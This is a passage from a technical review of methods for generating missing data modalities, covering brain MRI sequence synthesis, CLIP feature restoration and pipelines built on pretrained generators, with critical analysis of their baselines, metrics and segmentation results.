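The generator also receives the availability mask and a second list that marks the target. The loss covers only the target. During sampling, the system resets the seven real scans after every update so they cannot drift.

Without the mask, the network would have to infer from a uniform block of zeros that a scan was missing. When several sequences are missing, the target list specifies which one the network should produce.

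Sharing one network across targets does not necessarily reduce quality. WFM trains a single network of 82 million parameters on randomly chosen targets, while cWDM uses four networks with 326 million parameters in total. In preliminary tests, Tur and colleagues found that using separate WFM networks would change PSNR by no more than 0.1 decibels.

WFM and MOSAIC-Flow always train with exactly one sequence missing, so a hospital with only two of the four sequences cannot rely on them. *Exploiting Completeness Perception with Diffusion Transformer for Unified 3D MRI Synthesis* (Liu, Aung and colleagues, 2026) presents CoPeDiT, a latent diffusion model that randomly chooses how many sequences to hide during training and then which ones. With four sequences, a third of the training cases therefore lack one, a third lack two and a third lack three. The model adds noise only to the hidden sequences.

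CoPeDiT does not use an availability mask at inference. Its developers argue that masks may be unavailable or wrong in hospitals, and that a list of ones and zeros carries little information about the scans. They instead train an encoder to infer from the incomplete input how many sequences are missing and which ones, and pass the resulting features to the diffusion model. These richer features may well help, but most software can detect which files have arrived, so it seems unwise to discard a reliable, easily obtained mask in favour of a prediction.

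FlowMI, a model by Chen and colleagues, avoids the mask in a different way. It combines the encoders of the available scans in a product of experts, as MVAE does, which gives a latent for any subset of scans. Flow matching then moves this latent towards the one that the complete set would have given. Because the flow rarely reaches that latent exactly, Chen and colleagues also train the decoder on points along the path, so that a small error in the latent does not cause a large error in the image.

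Yasinzai and colleagues counted which combinations of MRI sequences occur in BrainScape, which pools 157 public datasets. Of 31,430 entries, 65% had only T1 and fewer than 5% had all four sequences. Their model, C-WFDM, therefore starts from T1 and generates the other sequences in a fixed order: T2 from T1, then FLAIR from T1 and T2, then contrast T1 from all three. Each step uses real scans where they exist and the model's earlier outputs otherwise, with a separate ControlNet for each target.

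In a chain like this, errors in one generated scan carry over to the next. For patients with tumours, the SSIM of the generated FLAIR fell from 0.873 with a real T2 scan to 0.855 with a generated one. For contrast T1, however, replacing the real T2 and FLAIR with generated versions raised PSNR from 21.48 to 22.69 decibels, while SSIM barely changed. This is odd because the real scans contain more information, so the model was evidently making poor use of them.

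### What to generate: scans, compressed scans or features

A generator can produce the missing modality in full, a compressed version of it, or only the features that the downstream model would have extracted.

| Output of the generator | What it keeps | Main cost | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scan | Everything the generator predicts | Memory for full-resolution layers | The scan |
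| Wavelet coefficients | The same, because the transform is exactly reversible | As many values as the scan, at an eighth of the positions | The scan, after an exact inverse |
| Autoencoder latents | Only what the autoencoder can reconstruct | Training an autoencoder; then far fewer values | The scan, with the decoder's own errors |
| Downstream features | Only what one encoder extracts | Little computation, but tied to that encoder | Nothing directly |

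Generating latents saves the most computation among the options that still produce an image. C-WFDM compresses a volume of 192 × 224 × 160 voxels to four volumes of 48 × 56 × 40, which hold one-sixteenth as many values, and generates a scan in seconds, while cWDM takes minutes. However, compression may erase a small lesion, and no generator working on the latents can then restore it. Developers can measure this loss before building a generator by encoding and decoding real scans and running the downstream model on the results.

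The choice of latent space also affects how hard the generator's task is. *SphereFlow* (2026) compares several encoders on T1 and contrast T1 slices. In the latent space of a VAE, two sequences of the same slice were eight times as far apart as two different slices of the same sequence. With DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, the ratio was 0.41, so a scan's position depends mostly on the anatomy rather than the type of scan. SphereFlow starts its flow at the features of the observed scan and moves the short distance to those of the missing one. A separate decoder for each sequence then turns the features into an image.

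A short distance between the source and target scans makes the translation easier to learn, but the target may still be hard to predict from the source. The small difference between T1 and contrast T1 includes whether a tumour takes up contrast, which is the part that matters clinically. An encoder that places the two scans close together may also have discarded some of that difference.

Generating only features makes sense when the sole aim is a prediction, because the generator needn't reproduce noise, texture or anything else the downstream model doesn't use. But a radiologist cannot check a feature vector for invented lesions, and replacing the downstream encoder means retraining the generator.

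### Restoring features for a vision-language model

Dai and colleagues generate CLIP features. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar features, and both stay frozen here. One diffusion model turns image features into text features, and another does the reverse. Both train on CC3M, which has about three million captioned images. For a post without text, the system encodes the image, generates text features in 50 steps, and passes both sets of features to a small classifier trained for the task.

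The method adds two components to standard diffusion. The first is a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale each feature channel according to the observed input and the noise level. The second is mutual training between two models, one that restores text features from an image and one that restores image features from text. Near the end of denoising, the features each model restores have to be good enough to help the other model with its own restoration. On the two datasets tested, the version with both components scored 1.5 to 3.3 points higher than plain diffusion.

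The main comparison covers four tasks. One input is missing in 70% of cases, text in half of them and images in the other half. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for film genres, where they are F1.

| Method | Film genres | News topics | Hate speech | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-aware prompts (Lee and colleagues) | 39.1 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 78.4 |
| DCP, a newer prompt method | 47.5 | 61.8 | 70.4 | 81.8 |
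| REDEEM, which generates features with the help of similar cases | 50.5 | 61.4 | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| MoRA, which fine-tunes the pretrained model | 51.6 | 63.4 | 74.9 | 82.3 |
| Feature diffusion (Dai and colleagues) | 57.9 | 66.6 | 83.0 | 84.1 |

The diffusion system outscores the best alternative by 2 to 7 points in every case. But the systems differ in more than how they handle a missing input. Lee and colleagues' prompts and REDEEM use an older pretrained model, and the diffusion system has its own classifier. The comparison also leaves out zero filling and a single-modality model with that same classifier.

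Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of generation. Dai and colleagues replaced the fixed placeholders in DCP and a similar prompt method with generated features. Scores rose in all 18 comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.0 points. In the setting of the table above, DCP gained 0.6 points on film genres, 0.8 on news and 0.9 on hate speech. The complete diffusion system beats DCP by 10.4, 4.8 and 12.7 points on the same tasks, so most of its lead seems to come from something other than generation, probably the classifier. But DCP may also make poor use of the generated features, since it was designed for placeholders. Running the new classifier with placeholders would show which explanation is right.

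The large outside dataset does not explain the lead either. When Dai and colleagues retrained the generator on just 68,000 captioned food images, the film score fell by only 1.5 points and the hate speech score by 3.7.

They describe the generated features as an information increment. Given the information limit, this increment can only be general knowledge of how images and captions go together. They also found that generated features separated film genres more sharply than real ones, and they count this as an advantage. The sharper separation could equally mean that the generator replaces the particulars of an unusual film with those of a typical one in its genre.

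### When the generator has nothing to work from

A common design fault is to condition the generator for a modality only on that modality. This can happen when a developer builds one generator per modality, each fed by its own encoder. The generator can score well in training by copying its input, but when the modality is missing in use, it receives the same blank input for every patient. MOSAIC-Flow prevents this by multiplying the inputs by the availability mask before conditioning the network on them.

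A generator that gets no information from the other modalities can at best draw from P(U) instead of P(U | O), which amounts to giving each patient a random person's scan. This doubles the expected squared error of mean filling. If a voxel varies between patients with variance σ², filling in the mean gives an expected squared error of σ², and an independent random draw gives 2σ². PSNR is then about 3 decibels lower, even though every scan looks realistic.

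C-WFDM builds on an earlier model, WFDM, which by design takes only the type of scan requested and details such as demographic and clinical data. WFDM can produce plausible brain scans for a research dataset, but it cannot fill in a particular patient's missing scans, so Yasinzai and colleagues added the ControlNets. FlowMI has the same limitation when every input is missing, because its product of experts then contains only the prior.

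To test whether a generator uses the observed inputs, researchers can run it on complete test cases with one modality hidden, then run it again with the observed inputs shuffled between patients and the random noise unchanged. If the error against the real scans does not rise, the generator is not using the information specific to each patient.

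## Using pretrained image, text and audio models as generators

The generators described so far all learn from cases in which the missing modality is present. A developer who has too few such cases can use general-purpose models that already convert text into images or sound, or images into text. Usually, a multimodal language model describes the observed input in words, a generator produces several candidates from that description, and a filter keeps the candidate that best matches the observed input. This requires no training, but it can require a lot of computation for each case.

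The generator has no access to details that the description leaves out. The description "a dog in a park" doesn't specify the breed or the weather, so the generator fills in both based on what it learned in training. This matters little if the task is to recognise a dog, but it matters a great deal if the task depends on a detail that nobody would think to mention.

### Generating from labels and from descriptions

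Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Text-to-image Model Assist Multi-modal Learning...?*, skipped the description and prompted the generator with the correct label. Their method, GTI-MM, is for training sets of video clips that have sound but mostly lack images. For clips labelled "drinking coffee", the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 receives the prompt "A photo of a person drinking coffee". The researchers generated 100 images per class and paired each incomplete clip with a random image from its class. They then tested the classifiers on complete clips, with these accuracies in percent:

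| Dataset | Training images missing | Remaining real images only, no sound | Sound, with zeros for missing images | Sound, with generated images | Sound, with all real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 95% | 67.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| ActivityNet | 95% | 17.1 | 17.5 | 58.0 | 65.7 |
| MiT10 | 99% | 61.3 | 57.7 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| MiT51 | 99% | 38.6 | 40.2 | 49.7 | 60.2 |

The gain on ActivityNet is large because the training set had fewer than five real images for each of its 200 classes. A generated image contains nothing specific to its clip, but it shows the classifier what the activity looks like. Real images do this better, and with 70% of UCF101's training images missing, a classifier trained on the remaining real ones started to outperform GTI-MM.

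GTI-MM needs the label to generate missing data, so it cannot fill gaps once the model is in use and labels are unknown. When test clips also lacked images, Feng and colleagues left those gaps empty and trained the model with modality dropout. Accuracy on UCF101 was 52.5% when 90% of test clips lacked images, barely above the 50.7% of a model that used only sound.

Generated audio did worse than generated images. On three of the four datasets, filling missing training audio with zeros gave better accuracy than using the audio generator AudioLDM 2. On UCF101, for example, accuracy was 87.0% with zeros and 79.9% with generated audio. Feng and colleagues suspect that the generated audio was of poor quality. Another possible reason is that audio generated from a label can reveal the label more clearly than a real recording does, so the classifier learns to rely too much on audio.

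Ke, He and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Bridger*, start from the observed input instead of the label. Their system fills in a missing image as follows:

1. The language model Qwen2-VL-7B lists the main objects in the text, with their number and attributes.
2. It converts the list into a graph of relations, such as (dog, on, sofa).
3. It writes five descriptions, each with a different emphasis, and Stable Diffusion XL turns each one into an image.
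4. The system builds a graph for each image and scores its similarity to the first graph. It adds the similarity between text and image according to two pretrained encoders, CLIP and BLIP, and keeps the image with the highest total.

For chest X-rays, the researchers replaced Stable Diffusion with a generator that others had trained on chest X-rays. So "training-free" means that the user trains nothing, but the method still needs a suitable generator to exist.

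They removed the image or the text from 70% of training cases, filled the gaps and retrained a classifier. The scores are F1 percentages.

| Training data | Everyday photos (COCO) | Film genres | Chest X-ray findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cases discarded | 70.3 | 47.2 | 31.5 |
| Best of four published methods | 72.3 | 49.1 | 36.8 |
| Knowledge Bridger | 77.9 | 55.2 | 46.3 |
| Complete data | 78.3 | 56.2 | 57.0 |

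Discarding 70% of the training set is a weak baseline. The published methods are a better test because they include the missing-aware prompts of Lee and colleagues, but the comparison omits zero filling and mean filling. The COCO result is also less surprising than it looks, because COCO's labels are the objects in the picture and a caption usually names the main ones.

Generating one candidate took 7 seconds per case, five took 40 seconds, and fifteen took 132. Compared with using five, using only one lowered F1 by 0.7 points on films and 8.5 on X-rays, while using fifteen raised it by at most 0.4 points. It is unclear how much of the difference between one and five the ranking explains. Choosing at random among the five candidates lowered F1 by only 3.8 points on X-rays, although a random choice should be about as good as a single candidate. Perhaps asking for five descriptions at once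 produces better descriptions.

### Forty-two combinations of generator, miner and filter

*How Far Are We from Generating Missing Modalities with Foundation Models?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, compares the parts of such a system more methodically. It covers 42 variants, using six generators (two each for images, text and audio) in seven set-ups. One set-up has only the generator, two add a filter, and four add both a filter and a miner, which is the paper's term for the model that describes the observed input.

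The miner was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The two filters were ImageBind, an encoder that gives matching images, texts and sounds similar features, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, prompted to judge the candidates. The researchers removed modalities from 30%, 50% or 70% of cases in four datasets. VGGSound, MSR-VTT and AudioCaps have images, text and sound, while COCO has images and text.

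Adding a filter improved the generated data on all four datasets, and the variant with GPT-4o as miner and Qwen as judge did best overall. The table shows how this variant's results on VGGSound changed with the number of candidates. Lower is better for both scores, and match error rate is roughly the share of words that don't match the reference text.

| Candidates | Image FID, 30% missing | Image FID, 70% missing | Seconds per image, 30% missing | Match error rate, 30% missing | Seconds per text, 30% missing |
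|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 129.79 | 118.91 | 23.8 | 0.61 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 72.11 | 61.26 | 65.9 | 0.51 | 19.8 |
| 25 | 63.27 | 62.19 | 107.8 | 0.47 | 30.1 |

Most of the improvement in the images comes from the first 15 candidates. At a 70% missing rate, generating the next ten adds 42 seconds and doesn't improve the images further. Giving the miner a more specific prompt improves them and takes less time. With five candidates at the same missing rate, prompting it to list objects and their locations lowered FID from 118.91 to 88.62.

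The FID values need careful interpretation because FID is biased upwards when the sets of images are small. At 30% missing, at most 273 of VGGSound's 910 test clips lack their image. This may explain why FID is usually better (lower) at 70% missing, although a higher missing rate does not make any single image easier to generate.

The task was also easier than it would be in practice. Ke and colleagues considered the datasets' captions too short, so they had GPT-4o write detailed new ones from the images. A system that reconstructs an image from its text therefore starts with a detailed description written from that image. The new captions may also favour GPT-4o as a miner when text is missing, because the reference text is in its style.

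For audio, every variant had a negative signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the error was larger than the part of the output that matched the real recording. However, this measure compares waveforms moment by moment, so even a perfect dog bark would score badly if it came half a second late. The other audio score, PESQ, measures speech quality on telephone lines, but many of these clips contain car horns and other environmental sounds. The classification results from GTI-MM are better evidence that the generated audio was poor.

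### High fidelity can add little accuracy

Ke and colleagues then built AFM2, an agentic system in which language models plan the steps and check the results. One model writes rules for what the miner should extract. A verifier scores each of five candidates from 1 to 5. If none reaches a threshold, the verifier writes feedback for another round. Thresholds between 4.0 and 4.5 worked best, and going beyond five rounds added little.

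With 70% of images missing on VGGSound, AFM2 reached an FID of 97.28 (lower is better), compared with 116.54 for Knowledge Bridger and 118.91 for the best earlier variant. But that variant used five candidates, and with fifteen it reached 61.26, much better than the agentic AFM2. The paper reports that AFM2 makes better use of time when the total number of candidates is equal, so its score here may come from a test with few rounds.

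To measure the effect on a task, the researchers filled the gaps in the training data, trained a small classifier on frozen ImageBind features, and tested it on complete cases. Removing the miner from AFM2 raised image FID by 71.12 but lowered the classifier's F1 by only 0.63 points, from 62.15 to 61.52. Removing the verifier raised FID by 13.17 and lowered F1 by 0.38 points. The results have no error bars, so F1 differences this small could be noise.

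For missing text, removing the miner raised the match error rate by just 0.09 but lowered F1 by 2.57 points. The size of a change in fidelity is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the task. For classifying sound events, the useful information in a picture may be that it contains a train, and even a poor image can show that. The classifier also has the other modalities for every training case, which limits the harm from a bad image. The study reports no run with zero filling, which would have shown how much there was to gain.

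*Knowledge Bridger* shows the same pattern. As the missing rate rose from 30% to 70%, the generated data became less similar to the real data on both COCO and the film dataset, while F1 rose by about half a point.

These tests show only whether generated data can help train a classifier that will receive complete inputs. When a modality is missing at inference, the classifier must classify a single case using a generated input, and an error that would average out over thousands of training cases can change the answer.

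### Tests with the modality missing in use

*Generating-Filtering-Ranking*, by Kuai, Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to that situation. Its system, GFR, generates ten candidates, filters them by comparing graphs of objects and relations, and ranks the rest with a model trained to prefer candidates that lead the classifier to the same label as the real data would. In the main tests, GFR appears to fill in test cases for a classifier trained on complete data, since the paper introduces retraining as a separate experiment. The table gives accuracy in percent with one modality missing in 70% of cases.

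| Dataset and missing modality | Complete input | Blank image or empty text | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, image | 82.4 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Food, text | 82.4 | 31.7 | 49.8 |
| Social-media sentiment, image | 70.3 | 60.8 | 64.8 |
| Social-media sentiment, text | 70.3 | 52.3 | 60.3 |
| Objects in photos, image | 84.0 | 63.0 | 83.0 |
| Objects in photos, text | 84.0 | 34.0 | 77.0 |

GFR beats the placeholders every time, but a frozen model with a blank input is a weak baseline. On the food dataset, if the 30% of cases that are complete score the usual 82.4%, the cases without text must score about 10% with an empty string and 36% with generated text. A classifier trained on the photographs alone would probably do much better than 36%, but the table doesn't include one. In the retraining experiment, on film genres, a prompt-based model trained on GFR's data did outperform missing-aware prompts.

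Filtering contributed little. On film genres, adding it to ranking raised F1 by 0.1 to 0.5 points, while adding ranking to filtering raised it by 0.7 to 1.3 points. GFR's lead over Knowledge Bridger is doubtful, because Kuai and colleagues quote results from Knowledge Bridger's smaller, 2-billion-parameter version. At a 70% missing rate on film genres, the 7-billion-parameter version lost 1.8% of the complete-data score, while GFR lost 6.6%. However, the classifiers and the patterns of missing data differed.

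Retrieval can supply details that a description lacks. In *OMG-Agent* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a short plan of the missing content, consisting of an entity, an action and a sentiment. The system uses the plan to find ten similar entries in a database, and a diffusion model generates features from the plan and the entries. OMG-Agent trains its generator on the task, unlike the systems above, which use pretrained generators unchanged.

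The researchers tested OMG-Agent on classifying opinions in video as positive or negative, with language, facial expression or voice missing in both training and use. On the CMU-MOSI dataset, at a missing rate of 70%, its accuracy was 76.4%, against 74.9% for the best rival, and their F1 scores were tied. With nothing missing, OMG-Agent led by 3.5 points. It had nothing to generate in that case, so much of its advantage probably comes from other parts of the model. Removing the planner lowered the score by 3.2 points at the 70% rate, but the researchers did this by feeding the generator random noise in place of the plan, and the noise itself could have lowered the score.

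Replacing real product images or descriptions with generated ones barely changed recall in online shopping recommendations. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Missing Modality Completion in Product Catalogues*, Fu, Deng and colleagues (2026) generated images from descriptions and descriptions from images in nine Amazon categories. They used six language models, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw the images. Average recall for the top ten recommendations was 0.0552 with real data, 0.0545 to 0.0550 with generated descriptions, and 0.0538 to 0.0543 with generated images.

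The generated images were far from the originals, with an average PSNR of about 8 decibels. A plain mid-grey image always scores at least 6, because no pixel can be off by more than half the intensity range. PSNR is a poor measure here, since many different photographs could show the same product. The recommendation result is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark compares generated data only with real data. A blank image might have done just as well, since the recommenders also use the other modality and customers' past choices.

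Stronger models have since overtaken the generators in all these studies. Even the 2026 papers use models such as Qwen2.5, Gemma-3, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Current models would probably produce more faithful images and better sound, but it is less clear that task scores would rise as much. Knowledge Bridger did better on X-rays with GPT-4o than with smaller models. But in the product benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote descriptions closer to the originals than the 72-billion-parameter one. Fu and colleagues also found only a weak link between content quality and recommendations.

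### Verifiers that share the generator's errors

A filter is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the generator. Suppose 20% of candidates contain a serious error and the filter accepts every correct candidate. If it misses 10% of the errors, 2% of all candidates are wrong but accepted, and the error rate among accepted candidates is 0.02 / 0.82 = 2.4%. If it shares the generator's weaknesses and misses 90% of the errors, the rate is 0.18 / 0.98 = 18%, barely better than the 20% without a filter. Generating more candidates doesn't solve this, because the filter keeps accepting the same kind of mistake.

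Different components of the systems above could easily make the same errors. In the 42-variant study, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B serves as a miner, a judge and one of the text generators. If it mistakes a cello for a guitar when describing an image, it may well approve a text about a guitar. In Knowledge Bridger, CLIP helps choose a candidate and then measures how similar that candidate is to the real data. Stable Diffusion XL also encodes its prompts with CLIP text encoders, so both the generator and the filter could miss a distinction that CLIP misses. None of these studies measures how often such shared errors occur.

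Even a perfect filter can check a candidate only against the observed input. If a radiology report mentions fluid around the lung, the filter can reject an X-ray without it, but it cannot catch an invented nodule if the report does not mention nodules. GFR's filter requires each candidate to contain every object in the observed input, plus something extra that earlier candidates lacked. This gives the ranking step more varied candidates but also lets invented objects through.

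Developers can test a filter on complete cases by hiding one modality and comparing the accepted and rejected candidates with the real data. A model from a different family or a human expert should make the comparison, counting specific errors as well as judging overall similarity.

Keeping only the best candidate also hides uncertainty. If a text is compatible with two diagnoses, a filter that prefers typical images may always choose images of the same one. As in the XOR example, running the downstream model on every completion and averaging the predictions can preserve that uncertainty. When 25 images already take 108 seconds, running a small classifier on all of them usually adds little time.

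## Measuring the gain in brain MRI segmentation

Brain MRI segmentation offers the most direct evidence on generated inputs. Large public collections contain scans with every sequence and expert tumour outlines, so researchers can withhold a sequence and measure how much of the lost Dice score a generated replacement recovers. The amount recovered depends heavily on which sequence is missing and which baseline the generator is compared with.

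### The BraSyn challenge

Li and colleagues describe BraSyn, a competition in which entrants train generators on 1,251 patients who have all four MRI sequences. For each test patient, the generator produces one randomly chosen missing sequence from the other three. The same pretrained segmenter, FeTS, then segments the completed set for every entrant. The organisers rank entrants on Dice for the enhancing tumour, the core (enhancing tumour plus dead tissue) and the whole tumour (core plus swelling and infiltrated tissue), and on SSIM inside and outside the tumour.

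Three entries show the range of results. Baltruschat and colleagues won in 2023 with the pix2pix system described earlier. *Two-Stage Approach for Brain MR Image Synthesis* (Cho, Park and Park, 2024) describes the 2024 winner, which generates a scan slice by slice and then corrects it with a 3D network. *Multi-modal brain MRI synthesis based on SwinUNETR* (Pang, Guo and Ye, 2025) uses an existing network almost unchanged, trained only to minimise squared error. The table gives median Dice on the hidden test set.

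| Entry | Enhancing tumour | Tumour core | Whole tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltruschat and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Cho and colleagues | 0.831 | 0.898 | 0.908 |
| Pang and colleagues | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.902 |

The 0.44 is strange, because the whole tumour is normally the easiest region to segment. Baltruschat and colleagues do not explain it, and the cause may be something other than the quality of their scans. All three entries had an SSIM of about 0.82, so that metric does not indicate a problem.

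Pang and colleagues' simple network scored within about 0.01 of the 2024 winner in every region. If the two entries were evaluated on the same test set, as their nearly identical SSIM scores suggest, a more elaborate generator improved segmentation very little.

Many patients also scored far below the medians. For enhancing tumour, Pang and colleagues report a median of 0.825 but a mean of 0.697, and a quarter of the patients scored below 0.60. The boundary error, measured at its 95th percentile, had a median of 3 mm and a mean of 31 mm. About a quarter of the test patients should be missing contrast T1, and these may largely be the patients who scored below 0.60. The results are not detailed enough to confirm this. Baltruschat and colleagues note that the organisers gave no further breakdown, and the later papers do not break down their results by missing sequence either.

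A bigger limitation is that none of the three papers reports a test score for segmentation with the missing fourth sequence filled with zeros, or with the real one. The challenge can therefore be used to rank generators, but not to measure how much any of them improves segmentation.

### When a model draws the reference outlines

The outlines for BraSyn's training and test patients began as the combined predictions of three segmentation algorithms. Neuroradiologists corrected these outlines and senior colleagues approved them, though they may still be slightly biased towards what such algorithms tend to draw.

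The validation outlines were not available to entrants, so Cho and colleagues and Pang and colleagues made their own by running a segmenter on the real scans. Their Dice scores therefore measure how closely the segmentation with a generated scan matches the segmentation with the real one. If the segmenter misses part of a tumour on the real scans, a generated scan that leads it to miss the same part scores higher than one that leads it to find the whole tumour.

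Pang and colleagues conclude that the segmentations did not differ significantly, but they report no significance test. Agreement with the outlines from the real scans averaged 0.90 for one tumour label but only 0.78 and 0.81 for the other two.

The validation results of Cho and colleagues are more informative because they show the effect of the Refiner, their 3D correction network. The Refiner receives the generated scan and the three real ones, and adds a small correction to the generated scan.

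| Generated scan | Enhancing tumour | Tumour core | Whole tumour | SSIM, healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 0.629 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.949 |
| After refinement | 0.736 | 0.790 | 0.932 | 0.943 |

Dice scores rose by more than 0.10 in every region, although the generated scans looked almost the same as before and became slightly less similar to the real ones. Cho and colleagues suggest that the Refiner makes tumours easier to distinguish from healthy tissue and smooths out small variations in white matter, including some present in the real scan.

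Part of the gain may come from 3D context, which the slice-by-slice generator lacks. But the Refiner has no new information about the patient, so the original generated scan must have been hard for FeTS to segment, and the correction made it easier. Like a block of zeros, though less obviously, the original scan was unfamiliar input to a frozen segmenter. A high score with FeTS may therefore not carry over to another segmenter. The validation gain in particular could be partly specific to FeTS, because FeTS produced both the reference outlines and the segmentations, and entrants could use it to tune their generators. The test scores depend less on outlines produced by FeTS, because experts had corrected the ones used for the test set.

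### CoPeDiT against an unfilled baseline

Liu and colleagues developed CoPeDiT, which infers from the scans themselves which sequences are missing. They included the baseline that BraSyn lacks, comparing a U-Net trained on three real sequences and one generated one with a U-Net trained on the three real sequences alone. They repeated the comparison with one real sequence and three generated ones, averaging over the four choices of real sequence. In a separate test, they gave the generated scans to a frozen nnU-Net trained on real scans.

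The table shows Dice in percent, averaged over the three tumour regions, for CoPeDiT and nine other generators.

| Source of the missing sequences | One missing, retrained U-Net | One missing, frozen nnU-Net | Three missing, retrained U-Net | Three missing, frozen nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real sequences only) | 84.1 | – | 83.4 | – |
| LDM | 86.0 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 80.9 |
| ControlNet | 86.9 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
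| Hyper-GAE | 86.9 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| MMGAN | 88.4 | 83.9 | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| MMT | 88.6 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 81.8 |
| DiffM⁴RI | 89.0 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 81.6 |
| ASLDM | 89.1 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| APT | 89.6 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 82.9 |
| M2DN | 89.9 | 85.2 | 86.9 | 81.4 |
| CoPeDiT | 90.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 85.1 |

With retraining, every generator beats the unfilled baseline. CoPeDiT adds 6.1 points when one sequence is missing and 4.3 when three are. This is the strongest evidence for generation in this section because the baseline never processes a blank input.

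The results are less favourable with the frozen segmenter. With three sequences missing, eight of the ten generators score below the U-Net that uses only the available sequences. With one missing, five of the ten score within half a point of that U-Net. The comparison is rough because the two segmenters differ in more than their training, but it suggests that much of the gain in the retrained columns depends on the segmenter learning to interpret generated scans.

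The unfilled baseline has puzzling scores for enhancing tumour: 81.6% with three real sequences, but 83.5% with only one. A single sequence should not do better than three, especially as three of the four single-sequence settings lack contrast T1.

Another study makes the 83.5% average for Liu and colleagues' baseline harder to believe. *D3Seg* (Ali, Mian and colleagues, 2026) compared segmenters designed to accept any combination of sequences, using 1,251 glioma patients from the same series of challenges. Given a single sequence, its own system scored about 60% for enhancing tumour with plain T1, T2 or FLAIR and about 86% with contrast T1, which averages roughly 67%. Even if Liu and colleagues' baseline scored 90% with contrast T1, it would need to average more than 80% on the other three sequences to reach 83.5%.

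For the whole tumour, the discrepancy goes the other way. Liu and colleagues' baseline scores 86.1% with one sequence missing. In Ali and colleagues' comparison, mmFormer, a transformer trained to work with missing sequences, scores between 90.5% and 93.0%, depending on which one is absent. That is about as good as the 91.4% Liu and colleagues get with CoPeDiT's generated scans. The two studies prepared and split their data differently, which could explain a few points of the gap between mmFormer and the baseline. But the baseline may well have been undertrained, and if so, a better one would remove much of CoPeDiT's lead. A comparison with modality dropout on the same patients would settle the question, but Liu and colleagues' segmentation tests do not include one.

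### SphereFlow and the 80% figure

The *SphereFlow* paper reports a larger gain, against a weaker baseline. It trained a 3D U-Net on complete scans, froze it, and tested it on all 14 combinations of one, two or three missing sequences out of four. Average Dice over the three regions was 0.319 with zero filling, between 0.508 and 0.593 with seven earlier generators, and 0.747 with SphereFlow. With all four real sequences, it was 0.855.

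They describe this as closing about 80% of the gap to complete input (0.747 − 0.319 is 80% of 0.855 − 0.319). But the 0.319 baseline comes from a frozen network given up to three blank inputs. The FLAIR dropout study showed that most of such a gap can disappear when the segmenter is trained to work without the missing scan. The 80% is therefore a reasonable guide for someone who can't retrain the segmenter, but it doesn't measure how much of the missing information SphereFlow recovers.

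The comparison among generators also tests how well fidelity metrics predict segmentation performance. One of the seven earlier generators, labelled Zhang after its first author, had the second-best PSNR, at 35.1 decibels, and the second-best FID, but its scans gave the lowest average Dice of all eight generators, 0.508. CodeBrain had a PSNR more than a decibel lower and reached 0.593. Someone choosing between these two generators by PSNR or FID would therefore have picked the worse one for segmentation. The SphereFlow paper suggests that Zhang's decoder may produce realistic images but lose details such as tumour boundaries and patterns of enhancement.

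SphereFlow leads on both fidelity and Dice. The results come from single training runs without error bars, but its lead of 0.15 over the next generator is probably too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the lead would remain if the segmenter were retrained on each generator's output. In Liu and colleagues' tests, retraining brought most of the generators much closer to the best one.

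### Generation against training for missing sequences

A 2025 study of children's brain tumours made the comparison missing from these papers, testing dropout training, generated scans, copied scans and zeros on both segmentation and survival prediction. It included 715 patients, plus 43 followed over time. With dropout training, missing sequences lowered Dice by at most 0.04, and generated scans were less effective for these tasks. *Using a generative adversarial network to generate synthetic MRI images* gives more mixed recommendations, but it favours a generated scan over a three-sequence model only for T2, whose absence does little harm to segmentation.

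Ali and colleagues study what generation can add to a segmenter that already handles missing sequences. Their system, D3Seg, encodes each sequence separately and fuses the resulting features. When contrast T1 or FLAIR is missing, a small diffusion model uses the available sequences to generate the features that the missing sequence's encoder would have produced. D3Seg doesn't generate T1 or T2 features, because those sequences matter less.

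The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time and tested each version with only FLAIR and plain T1 available. Scores are Dice coefficients, in percent.

| Version | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fusion | 91.6 | 79.4 | 63.1 |
| Plus weighting by how sequences relate | 92.2 | 79.7 | 64.4 |
| Plus generated contrast T1 features | 92.6 | 80.3 | 65.5 |
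| Plus correction of likely errors | 92.6 | 80.8 | 65.9 |

Generating the contrast features added 0.4 to 1.1 points. The new weighting of sequences, which generates no features, added slightly more for enhancing tumour. The last step, which moves probability from swelling to enhancing tumour where the network has likely missed enhancing tumour, added another 0.4 points. These gains are all small compared with the gain from the real contrast scan, which would raise the enhancing tumour score to about 87%.

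This is a fairer estimate of what generation contributes than a comparison with zeros, since the rest of the segmenter stays the same. But the diffusion model also adds parameters and a training objective, and either could account for part of a one-point gain.

### Results for each missing sequence

Averages over all patterns of missing sequences combine easy cases with nearly impossible ones. The SphereFlow paper also gives results for each pattern, and the table shows those with exactly one sequence missing. Scores are Dice for the frozen U-Net, averaged over the three regions. With complete input, the U-Net scored 0.86.

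| Missing sequence | Zeros | Seven earlier generators | SphereFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.85 |
| T2 | 0.82 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.85 |
| FLAIR | 0.27 | 0.68–0.81 | 0.84 |
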